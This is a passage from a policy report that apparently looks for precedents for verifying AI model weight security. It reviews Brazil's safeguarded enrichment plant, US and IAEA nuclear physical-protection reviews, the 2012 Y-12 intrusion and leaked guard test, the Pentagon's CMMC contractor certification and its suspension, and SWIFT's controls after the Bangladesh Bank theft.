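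The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that the apparent terms allowed Brazil to cover the bearings in the plant's first module. Brazil had reportedly worried that it would have only two hours to hide the sensitive parts before inspectors entered. Under New START, by contrast, hosts had time to cover objects around a warhead after the inspectors had chosen a missile. Short notice makes it harder for an operator to disconnect a secret pipe before inspectors arrive, but it also gives an honest operator a reason to leave its covers up permanently.

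Inspectors do not need to see the bearings to trace where the gas goes, so this compromise gave up much less assurance than the original screens would have, but it still gave up some. Inspectors who can examine a whole machine can estimate how much uranium it can enrich. Otherwise they depend more on the host's figure, and if the machine is better than declared, the host has spare capacity for secret work. They also have to trust that a fixed cover hides only what the host says it does.

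The covers also kept inspectors from testing Brazil's reason for having them. Milhollin and Palmer doubted that Brazil feared the IAEA would leak its secrets, and suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design had come from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge company, whom German authorities wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. Milhollin and Palmer cite evidence that he had also helped Brazil. If they were right, the covers hid an embarrassing purchase, which is a separate matter from diverting uranium. Outsiders could not settle the question because the best evidence was behind the covers. Managed access usually leaves this kind of doubt, because a host cannot prove why something is secret without revealing part of the secret.

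Morrison, in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, records that Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006.

### Submarine fuel

Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which would carry uranium where inspectors cannot visit it for long periods. Article 13 of the four-party agreement provides for special procedures when a country uses safeguarded material in naval propulsion. In a letter of 10 December 2021, Brazil asked to open talks on these procedures, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023). In a 2026 statement, the Government of Brazil said it had consulted both agencies regularly since 2022. It wants procedures that protect sensitive technology and still let the IAEA confirm that nobody has diverted the fuel.

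Nuclear submarines are difficult to inspect because they carry a lot of uranium on missions "out of sight of inspectors", as Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said of a similar South Korean project (The Korea Herald, *Seoul, IAEA begin expert talks on nuclear submarine safeguards*). Inspectors could measure the fuel before it enters the submarine and after it comes out, which is close to what Brazil first offered at Resende. But the measurements may be years apart, and a diversion could go unnoticed for that long. Brazil says it will use low-enriched uranium, which lowers the risk because a thief or a future government would have to enrich it further to make a bomb.

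The agencies have time to work on this. Brazil plans to finish the submarine by 2037, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva promised money for the project in August 2026 on a visit to the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó, which Argentines had visited in the 1980s.

### Whether neighbours go easy on each other

ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* attributes the agency's reputation to steady political commitment, support from both countries and its independence in carrying out inspections. ABACC is not a neutral judge of its own reputation, but diplomats elsewhere have also taken an interest in the model. During United Nations talks on a weapons-free zone in the Middle East, they invited an ABACC officer to explain how the two countries built confidence and reached their agreement.

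The model's main practical advantage is its inspectors' expertise. A person who works in a fuel factory knows where material tends to collect and which of a manager's explanations are implausible. The visitors to the Leningrad institute in 1991 would have benefited from a colleague with that knowledge. The model also discourages obstruction. Each country's inspectors can enter the other's enrichment facilities, so a government that obstructs a visit can expect the other to do the same.

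But mutual exposure can also make inspectors lenient. Argentina has two enrichment facilities, and if it had insisted on a full view of Brazil's centrifuges, it would have found it hard to refuse Brazil a full view of its own plants. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* says that both countries demanded protection for their technology, and that their agreement with the IAEA included special inspection rules to prevent full disclosure of enrichment plants.

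ABACC's structure does little to offset that shared interest. Each country has two Commission members, so neither can outvote the other. ABACC (2016) lists Argentina's two members in 2004 as the foreign ministry's director for international security, nuclear and space affairs and the president of the national nuclear regulator. Both posts require knowledge of the subject, but a diplomat has reasons to avoid a quarrel with Brazil, and a regulator may not welcome findings about sites it supervises. The inspectors' careers depend on the two countries' nuclear industries. A long run of clean reports cannot show whether any of this matters, because two countries that overlooked each other's violations would produce the same reports as two that complied.

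The best reply to this objection is that the IAEA carries out parallel inspections. To hide a breach, the two countries would also have to deceive IAEA inspectors, who come from many countries and have no Argentine or Brazilian plant to protect. In 2004 the IAEA held out for about seven months for a better view of Resende, and obtained one. Outsiders also check the Argentine and Brazilian laboratories that analyse ABACC's samples, through comparison exercises that the IAEA organises.

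The two inspectorates are not fully independent of each other, however. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, and both agencies audit with its software. Sharing saves money and spares the plants a second round of visits, but a faulty or doctored camera could mislead both agencies. The IAEA also has narrower rights in Brazil and Argentina than in the many countries that have signed an additional protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and wider access to places that a state has not declared. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, has accepted the four-party agreement as an equivalent guarantee "in political terms", according to a Brazilian policy document published by the Cyber Policy Portal. This acceptance does not give inspectors the right to enter undeclared buildings.

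## Guarding nuclear material: bilateral visits, peer review and self-assessment

The IAEA's inspectors in Brazil and Argentina look for signs that a government has diverted uranium to weapons. Protecting uranium from thieves is a separate task, called physical protection, and no international body inspects states for it. It has the same purpose as model weight security, so it is the closest precedent so far. The United States sends officials to foreign sites that hold American nuclear material, and the IAEA sends teams of experts to countries that invite them. Operators also assess themselves, as a contractor did at the Y-12 weapons site in Tennessee before three trespassers reached the wall of its uranium store in 2012.

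### A standard without inspectors

Governments measure physical protection against IAEA recommendations known by their document number, INFCIRC/225. They classify nuclear material by type, quantity and enrichment. Category I, which needs the strictest protection, starts at 2 kilograms of separated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh, highly enriched uranium. A state that follows the recommendations keeps its material behind barriers, sensors and alarms. It also controls how staff handle the material, and trains and equips guards to respond to an attack.

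Compliance with the recommendations is voluntary. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, quotes the fourth revision as saying that responsibility for physical protection in a state "rests entirely with the Government of that State". Other states have no right under it to check. American officials told GAO that the main treaty on the subject, which then covered material in international transit, gave them no such right either.

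Two reasons for leaving the job to each government are that it has a strong interest in guarding material on its own territory and that it may know of threats it can't discuss with foreigners. But a bomb made from stolen uranium might go off in another country, so a government that guards its uranium badly does not bear all of the risk.

### American visits to foreign sites

The United States has exported an estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, 27 of which were in force in 2011. Nearly all the agreements require partners to protect the material adequately, and most provide for consultations on whether they do, but none gives the United States the right to inspect the sites. American officials can demand material back if a partner without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards, but not because its security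 is poor. They have never made such a demand.

American teams have visited nuclear sites abroad since 1974, with the host's permission. Their members come from the Energy and State Departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and, since 1988, a Defense Department agency. A team first discusses the host's regulations with the government, then tours the site, usually a research reactor, and compares what it sees with INFCIRC/225. Officials give priority for visits to countries with Category I material, and also consider earlier bad results and any expected change in a country's stock.

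The teams made 55 visits from 1994 to 2010. They found that the site met the guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the agencies' records were missing. Sites passed on 49 per cent of all visits, or 56 per cent of those with a known result. Neither figure is an estimate for all foreign sites, because officials did not choose the sites at random and did not visit many important ones.

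| What GAO checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Did teams visit countries with Category I American material at least every five years, as officials intended from 1987? | They did for two countries and, by GAO's estimate, did not for 21 |
| Had teams seen the sites with such material? | They had never visited 12 sites that had received it, or four more that still held it |
| How soon did teams return to sites that fell short? | In 13 of 21 cases it took five years or longer |

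Some visits led to substantial security improvements. Energy Department officials said that the team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, video cameras and vehicle barriers at one facility, and that the country installed them. GAO's auditors went to a site where the government had approved a new protection plan after an American visit. They saw a 12-foot fence under construction and an armed guard outside the building that held Category I material, but the host did not let them inside.

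Other hosts gained less or resisted. Staff at one site described the American visit as a "tour" and received no written findings. At a research reactor where a team found many problems in the early 2000s, the supervisor replied that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. Both points were correct, so a visitor can insist on little under a voluntary standard.

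Energy Department officials told GAO that the best measure of the visits' success was that no American material had been stolen from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two rods of low-enriched fuel disappeared from one. This is weak evidence, because the United States had no full inventory of its material abroad and might not have known about a theft. In a 1993 report, its agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of the 17,500 kilograms, less than 7 per cent. The facility that lost the rods was still well below the guidelines in 1990, so even the known theft had not led to prompt security improvements.

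GAO recommended that new cooperation agreements include a right of access. All three agencies involved disagreed because they thought the change unnecessary and feared it would strain sensitive relationships. Two of them also warned that partners would demand the same access to American sites. The State Department added that hosts had let teams into every site the teams had asked to see. GAO accepted the point about reciprocity but noted that an arrangement with India already included stronger access rights. The State Department's claim is also little evidence about access to sites the teams never asked to see, and GAO found problems with access in some high-income countries when it reviewed the visit records.

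The gaps persisted. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported a new GAO finding that 11 foreign sites had gone more than 20 years without a security visit from an American team. Together the sites held over 3,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the United States. GAO also found that the agencies had still not completed an inventory of American plutonium abroad and considered one impractical and unwarranted.

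When persuasion fails, the owner of nuclear material may be able to take it back. By 2011 an Energy Department programme had returned more than 1,240 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium to the United States from two dozen places. For nine years one country refused American help with security at a research reactor, and the dispute ended only when all its highly enriched uranium had been removed. But the programme could not accept 12,400 kilograms of the exported uranium, mostly because the United States had no approved way to dispose of that type of fuel.

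### Peer review by invitation

Since 1995, the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) has sent teams to countries that request them. The service is purely advisory. Each team is close to a joint panel because most of its experts come from other member states, but the IAEA assembles the team and adds its own staff.

A mission to Pakistan from 28 September to 9 October 2026 was fairly typical. A former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator led a team of seven, with experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia and two IAEA staff. They reviewed Pakistan's nuclear security laws, met officials and visited one facility, a power reactor in Karachi that shut down permanently in 2021 and still stored used fuel. The IAEA then announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime" and that the facility applied it properly. It said the team had made recommendations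 but did not disclose them.

News coverage can extend the praise in such an announcement beyond what the mission assessed. Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026), an Indian news report on the mission, gives Pakistan's weapons a clean bill of health in its headline, although the only site the team assessed was a closed civilian power station.

Missions elsewhere have been similar in scale. Nuclear Engineering International describes a 12-day visit to Bangladesh by eight people, including a Russian and an American. Rivals can evidently work together on a third country's security, which is much easier than opening their own sites to each other. The service has also grown beyond fences and guards, and its five modules now cover the national system, nuclear facilities, transport, other radioactive material, and information and computer security. A follow-up mission to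 Switzerland was the first to cover all five, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The team puts its detailed findings in a report that the IAEA treats as "Highly Confidential" and shares only with the host (IAEA, 2016). The host can then ask for training or technical help, or it can do nothing without any other government knowing.

IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service* reports that the first missions took place in Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and that missions had gone to 60 countries by the hundredth, in Zambia. The IAEA had completed 49 missions by the end of 2010, and the Pakistan mission was the 112th. This growth shows that governments want the service, but they may want the public endorsement as much as the advice.

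Much less is known about whether missions improve security. Two favourable accounts come from the host countries themselves. Robin Grimes, a British government scientist, said missions were valuable because they gave Britain access to other countries' expertise, according to Daily Energy Insider, and Pakistan's regulator said the mission team's findings would serve as a baseline for improvements. The IAEA has published a collection of a hundred good practices from a hundred missions (IAEA, *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*), but the faults they found remain in confidential reports.

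A return visit would show whether a host had acted on the recommendations. When the service was 25 years old, the IAEA counted 96 reviews, including 22 follow-ups, in 57 countries, so at least 35 of those countries had never had a follow-up. Some had received their first mission too recently for one, but a country that has ignored its recommendations can also choose not to invite the team back.

### The night at Y-12

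Y-12, in Oak Ridge, processes and stores uranium for the American nuclear weapons programme. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the country. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three people cut through three fences, defaced the building that stores highly enriched uranium and beat on its outer wall with a hammer before anyone stopped them.

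A month later, the Energy Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which describes how the federal government had come to think so well of the site. The contractors assessed their own performance, and the department's local office used those self-assessments for its quarterly reports, which described the guards and equipment favourably. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's arm for weapons sites, then used the quarterly reports to give the contractors high ratings. A reader in Washington would have seen several favourable documents, all based on the contractors' self-assessments.

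The one separate check was in May 2012, when the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security reviewed the alarm system and found that it was very likely to detect an intruder. The alarms did go off on 28 July, but almost everything that should have followed went wrong.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fixed camera covering the place where they broke in | It had been out of service for about six months |
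| Another security device | One of its features, which would probably have exposed the intruders at once, was not working, and nobody knew for how long |
| Officer at the nearest post | The officer checked with a movable camera, against the rules, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture |
| A second officer | The officer silenced an alarm without looking outside |
| Guards who heard the hammering | They assumed it was maintenance work |
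| First officer to reach the scene | The officer took a phone call in the car, noticed the intruders only when they came over to surrender, and then let them fetch things from their backpacks |

A supervisor finally secured the scene. The inspector general's office found "troubling displays of ineptitude", but it traced many of the failures to decisions that managers had made long before. The department required staff to start critical repairs within 24 hours. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas classified cameras as critical equipment, but Y-12 did not, so its camera repairs could wait. Technicians at Y-12 also tested only whether a device sent a signal, so they missed the broken feature.

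The contractors and federal officials at the site received a daily list of faulty equipment and knew the repair backlog was growing, but they did not work out the combined effect of the faults. Whenever a device was out of order, managers relied on sending a guard to look. A senior NNSA official thought this practice, together with frequent false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. Federal officials said that under a new system of contractor governance, they could not order repairs as long as guards were substituting for the broken equipment. One also said they had been instructed to look at whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did it.

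The inspector general's office concluded that contractor governance and federal oversight had both missed early signs of trouble, and that confidence in the site's security was unjustified. It did not accuse the contractors of falsifying their self-assessments. The contractors had better evidence than any visitor could have gathered in a week, including that daily list, and still misjudged the site's security. An outside reviewer who asked for the list and walked to each faulty device would have had a good chance of finding the broken camera.

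Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the intrusion, and NNSA told the main contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. But one repaired camera broke down again within days. The DOE Office of Inspector General returned to the subject three years later in *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes the audit and reports that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrading its physical security system, which both the project's managers and outside experts thought needed "extensive reengineering".

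### The test in the patrol car

A month after the intrusion, the Office of Health, Safety and Security began a full inspection of Y-12. It planned to give a sample of guards a written knowledge test on 30 August. At about eleven the night before, an inspector found a copy of the test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the questions, so no guard took the leaked version.

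According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012), the leak began when the inspectors emailed the test, with its answers, to the main contractor and the local federal office to check that the questions suited the site. The federal security official who received it did not think commenting was his job. The main contractor forwarded it to a manager at the company that supplied the guards, who passed it to two of his officers. One officer mentioned the questions at a daily meeting and sent them to the shift captains as a study aid. The questions then reached lieutenants and ordinary guards.

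The guards' employer insisted that nobody had meant to cheat. The inspector general's office had no direct proof that anyone had, but it did not find the denial believable because the document was clearly labelled as a test. The officer who sent it to the captains had also warned them that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions during an audit. He said he had only meant that the information was sensitive.

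NNSA blamed a contractor official for abusing the trust placed in him. The inspector general's office thought the problem went beyond one person's conduct. Federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guarding to check a test, so inspectors had to show it to the people they were about to examine. A senior official of the main contractor said he had handled inspection material the same way at another site, which suggests that earlier leaks may have gone unnoticed.

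In an earlier case at Y-12, the inspector general's office found in 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before a performance test. The office also received information about improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. A good score at Y-12 was therefore doubtful evidence of how well guards would perform in an unannounced attack.

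After the 2012 leak, the inspectors began using emails that recipients could not forward, and in at least one case they checked test material with the site in person. Under New START, inspectors choose what to inspect only after the host has declared everything, and this approach would also suit a written test. Examiners could ask a site to review several hundred questions, then choose 20 on the day of the test. If the whole list leaked, guards would have to learn most of their job to prepare from it. Surprise is harder to keep for a mission like IPPAS, because the host invites the team and arranges its visits.

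### Confidential and published results

The public knows that foreign sites fell short on 21 visits by American teams because GAO reviewed the teams' records. GAO first wrote a classified report and then a public summary that did not identify those sites. A thief gains little from the total, but a member of Congress can use it to ask why so many return visits took five years. The IAEA could publish similar totals for IPPAS, such as how many recommendations its teams make and how many a later team has confirmed as complete. Without them, outsiders can't tell a mission that found serious weaknesses from one that found none.

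Confidentiality probably makes governments more willing to invite a team, since few would volunteer if they expected the press to report their security weaknesses. It is harder to judge whether confidentiality also makes hosts more open once the team arrives, because almost all the evidence comes from the hosts and the IAEA, and both want the programme to look successful.

The Y-12 case suggests that privacy alone doesn't make an assessment frank. Frankness may depend more on what readers can do to the people under review than on how many readers there are. The Y-12 contractors wrote their self-assessments for federal officials, not for the public, but those officials used them to rate the contractors' performance. An IPPAS team can't take away a host's contract or its uranium, so a host has less to fear from telling it the truth.

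But a reviewer with no power over the host can't force repairs. Publishing the findings helps only if someone with power acts on them. GAO published its criticisms in 2011, the agencies rejected most of them, and four years later 11 important sites had still not been visited in two decades. Pending sales seem to have provided more leverage. In two cases after 2000, a partner country applied for additional highly enriched uranium, and an American team then visited the site that was to receive it. That leverage was already shrinking by 2011, as fewer countries relied on the United States for highly enriched fuel. However, growing demand for low-enriched uranium gave officials a new reason to ask for visits.

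## Defence contractors and banks: from self-attestation to outside assessment

At Y-12, officials in Washington relied on contractors' own accounts of how well they guarded uranium. For years the US Defense Department likewise relied on its weapons suppliers to attest to their own security, and the SWIFT payment network relied on the banks that use it to do the same. Both decided that self-attestation was not enough. SWIFT has required banks to back their attestations with an independent assessment since 2021. The Defense Department planned to make outside assessment a common condition of winning contracts from 10 November 2026, but suspended the plan four months before that date.

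### A hundred and ten requirements and one score

The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which the government does not classify but still requires them to protect. Technical drawings of military parts are a common example. Since 2016 the department has required these companies to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements from the standards institute whose larger catalogue RAND used for its SL3 controls. They include rules on who can log in, how a company monitors its network and what it does after a break-in. A companion document divides the requirements into 320 objectives that an assessor can check one at a time.

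At first, a contractor accepted the standard by signing a contract that included it. Between March 2015 and June 2018, contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the department, and the defence secretary asked for an audit. The auditors selected 26 companies with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate the contracts of only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defence industry association NDIA.

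The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that the companies did not consistently meet the requirements. Some had failed to introduce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Inside Defense, the audit also found that the armed services and defence agencies had no process for verifying whether contractors used the required controls. Nine companies are too few to show how common the failures were among 200,000, but without such a process, the department's own officials probably could not have given a figure either.

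A rule that took effect on 30 November 2020 required contractors to assess themselves against the 110 requirements and post their scores in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on the requirement's importance. The lowest possible score is −203. A single number lets a contracting officer compare companies quickly, but it does not show which controls are missing. A company with no multifactor authentication loses five points, so it can still score 105. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits outside assessors for the department, considers multifactor authentication the most valuable control against the attacks that contractors report most often.

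The rule also left out many contracts. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, the rule applied only to contracts awarded or extended after it took effect. A company with a long contract from 2019 could keep working under it without posting a score.

The 2019 audit came too early to compare scores with practice, and the clearest public comparison comes from a legal case. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its own consultant told it the true score was −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the US Justice Department. Cases that reach prosecutors are likely to be among the worst, so the 246-point gap does not indicate the typical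 error.

Honest companies also overrate themselves. The Cyber AB has to meet the same 110 requirements, and it assessed itself before undergoing a practice assessment and then a government one. It admits that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" of the later two. It blames a conflict of interest that it thinks most companies share. The staff who report a gap to management are usually the staff who should have closed it, so any fault they find reflects badly on their own work. Because the Cyber AB would benefit from a return to compulsory outside assessment, its claim that self-assessment has failed across the industry deserves some caution. Its account of its own mistakes is more credible, because an accreditation body gains little by admitting that it misjudged its own security.

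### When a false attestation costs money

A company that overstates its compliance with security standards to the US government can face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for whether the claim is true. The government can recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which gives people inside the company a financial reason to report it.

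On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, whose work supported the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and the American space agency NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) summarises the allegations, which cover January 2018 to October 2024:

- For much of that time the companies had no proper security plans describing their systems and the controls on them.
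- They had not fully introduced the required controls, including some against network intrusion.
- They had not carried out plans to correct known deficiencies.
- They had submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security.
- From February 2023 they had stored engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the required standard.

The government did not allege any theft. Under this law, a company can owe millions for misdescribing its security even if no attacker exploits the weaknesses. A signature is therefore more valuable to the party relying on it, because the signer risks liability before any theft happens. The law also gives companies a reason to report poor scores honestly, since the legal risk lies mainly in falsely claiming good ones.

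The threat of the False Claims Act works only if companies expect to be caught. Suppose a company can save $600,000 by leaving out controls, and a false attestation would cost it $13 million if the government found out. If the company puts the chance of that at 1 per cent, the expected penalty is $130,000, which is less than it would save. Complying is cheaper only if the chance exceeds about 4.6 per cent. The Cyber AB argues that the department has already tried self-attestation under this threat and that it "does not work".

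Enforcement is also slow. The alleged failures at ILC began almost nine years before the settlement, so any information that leaked in the meantime could not have been recovered. But investigations do produce knowledge that can help other companies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) draws on the office's own audits and its work for the Justice Department's fraud cases.

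### Who has to assess whom

The department responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), mainly to verify that companies met their security requirements. It added few requirements for most companies, since they already had to meet the 110. After complaints about the first version's complexity, the department simplified it. In the current version, the sensitivity of the information a company handles determines who assesses the company.

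| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses it, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information unrelated to defence | 110 | The company, every three years |
| 2, certified | Controlled information related to defence | 110 | An accredited outside firm, every three years |
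| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | The government's own assessors, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, a company must also affirm every year that it still meets the requirements. The affirmation covers the time between assessments, when an outside assessor would not notice a lapsed control.

The government assessors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a small shared agency in this report's terms. They assess contractors for the most sensitive contracts, and they assess the outside firms before those firms can assess anyone else. The department leaves most of the work to those firms.

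The rollout began on 10 November 2025 and was to take three years. In Phase 1 the department could ask for self-assessments. Phase 2, due a year later, would have brought in outside certification at Level 2, and Phase 3 would have added the government assessments at Level 3. (The phases are steps in the timetable, while the levels describe what a contract demands.)

### The cost of passing and the shortage of assessors

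Estimates of the cost of CMMC vary widely because they cover different things. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The federal Small Business Administration put the cost of compliance at close to $600,000 for some companies and said the burden affected more than 100,000 small businesses, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

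Lyndon Lattie runs SmartCert, a company of five people. He told a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs he needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is nearly $40,000 for each member of staff.

The assessment accounts for only part of such a bill. The Cyber AB says the most daunting part of the cost is introducing and maintaining the controls. A company that holds controlled information has been obliged to meet the 110 requirements for a decade, whether or not anyone checks, but an outside assessment makes it much harder to put off paying for them. When small firms say they cannot afford certification, some probably mean that they cannot afford to meet the standard and had not fully met it before.

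The Cyber AB's list of its own expenses includes an outside company to run much of its security, a special government version of Microsoft's cloud services and the practice assessment. It also includes the long time that staff from across the organisation spent on documents. A standard that assessors can check from documents encourages companies to do this kind of work. The Cyber AB thinks the work did less for its security than the other items, because much of the wording was there to satisfy assessors.

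Small firms also object to how the government decides what needs protection. At the November hearing they said that defence agencies and large contractors often marked too much information as controlled, or marked it inconsistently. A company then has to secure a whole package of data when only a small part is sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said she could not send her suppliers only the harmless parts of a drawing. A firm that heat-treats a component needs the details. If it cannot meet the security requirements, the military may lose one of the few firms that do the work.

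She and Lattie wanted clearer marking. Lattie and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces, so that small suppliers could use sensitive files without building systems to store them. Giddens thought that would help, but pointed out that machinists would still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

Even companies willing to pay might have to wait. In December 2025 the department had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would eventually need outside certification at Level 2, or roughly 25,500 a year over a three-year cycle. The rules require at least three certified assessors for each assessment, including one who checks its quality. If all 1,100 worked full time in groups of three, each group would have to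 complete about 70 assessments a year to meet that demand, more than one a week. About 2,000 companies obtained certificates between early 2025 and August 2026.

The Cyber AB expected there to be enough assessors by the end of 2028. Defence officials told GAO that they had not assessed how to deal with a shortage, because the supply of assessors was outside their control. They planned to waive the requirement where necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of finding out whether companies had the controls.

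The Cyber AB suggests cutting the minimum team from three assessors to two and replacing a government background check that takes several months with a commercial one. Both changes would increase assessment capacity. A smaller team would also have fewer people to notice a mistake, although a company with one small, well-documented network may not need three assessors.

A large body of assessors is also slow to adapt when the rules change. NIST published a new version of the standard in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the old one. The people who train assessors told GAO that they might need up to a year to update their courses and exams after the department changes the rules.

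The certificates can also discourage improvement, because a company that makes a significant change to a certified network has to pay for another complete assessment, even if the change makes the network safer. The Cyber AB wants assessors to be able to examine only what has changed, and wants companies with continuous automatic monitoring to face fewer checks.

### The suspension of Phase 2

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and every later step. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said CMMC imposed "prohibitive compliance costs" on small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The department wanted more companies to compete for its work and wanted to buy new equipment faster. It set up a task force to review the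 programme.

National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that contracting officers may now ask only for self-assessments, and must remove any requirement for certification by an outside firm or a Level 3 assessment by the government from current solicitations. Contractors must still meet the 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department says it will enforce the standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification*.

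How much has been lost depends on how many companies the government's assessors visit and how they select them. If they visited a few hundred a year and companies could not predict which, many companies might check their scores more carefully, as Russian officers had to do with their warhead declarations. If the visits are rare or go mainly to the largest contractors, the department will be relying on much the same self-attestation that its auditors criticised in 2019, except that companies now have to report a score to it.

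The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents chose to write in, and many would have had to pay for an assessment, so the result measures opposition to the programme rather than its value. Davies also criticised CMMC for focusing on a company's state at one point in time. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to a self-assessment every three years.

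Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short-term and medium-term steps by late October. Lattie told the November hearing that the task force agreed clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Phase 2 was still on hold then. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that President Trump chose Davies as acting national cyber director that month, and that it was unclear whether she would also keep her post at the department.

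In a survey that summer, 78.2 per cent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, and 21.9 per cent had delayed or slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The survey came from Redspin, which sells these assessments, and the respondents may have been keener on certification than most contractors.

In its figures for large contractors, only 23.3 per cent said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5 per cent had not decided. A large contractor that shares drawings with a small one has its own reasons to want proof of security. Customer demand could therefore keep outside assessment going in part of the industry even while the government does not require it.

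### SWIFT after the Bangladesh Bank theft

SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative, tried to use this kind of pressure between customers. It carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 institutions worldwide. A bank that receives an instruction through SWIFT can tell which institution's system sent it, but not whether a thief was using that system.

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They used its SWIFT connection to send 35 orders, worth nearly $1 billion, for payment from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most did not go through, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The thieves had installed software that hid their orders from the bank's staff. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and had connected its computers with second-hand switches that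 cost $10 each. SWIFT said nobody had broken into its own network.

In 2017 SWIFT published a common set of controls for all its customers, 16 of them mandatory and 11 advisory. For example, banks had to separate the computers they used for SWIFT from the rest of their network and use multifactor authentication. SWIFT has since made several of the advisory controls mandatory, so the advisory list gives banks notice of what may be required later.

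Every customer had to attest to its level of compliance by the end of 2017 and every year after that. The attestations go into a database. A bank can ask to see the attestation of another bank it does business with, and the other bank decides whether to grant access. SWIFT can also tell a bank's national supervisor if the bank has not attested or does not comply.

SWIFT announced in January 2018 that 89 per cent of its customers, which sent over 99 per cent of the messages on its main service, had attested by the first deadline. A year later the share of customers had risen to 94 per cent. Both figures are rates of attestation. The first deadline required a bank only to state its level of compliance, so a bank that truthfully admitted it lacked half the controls would have counted towards the 89 per cent.

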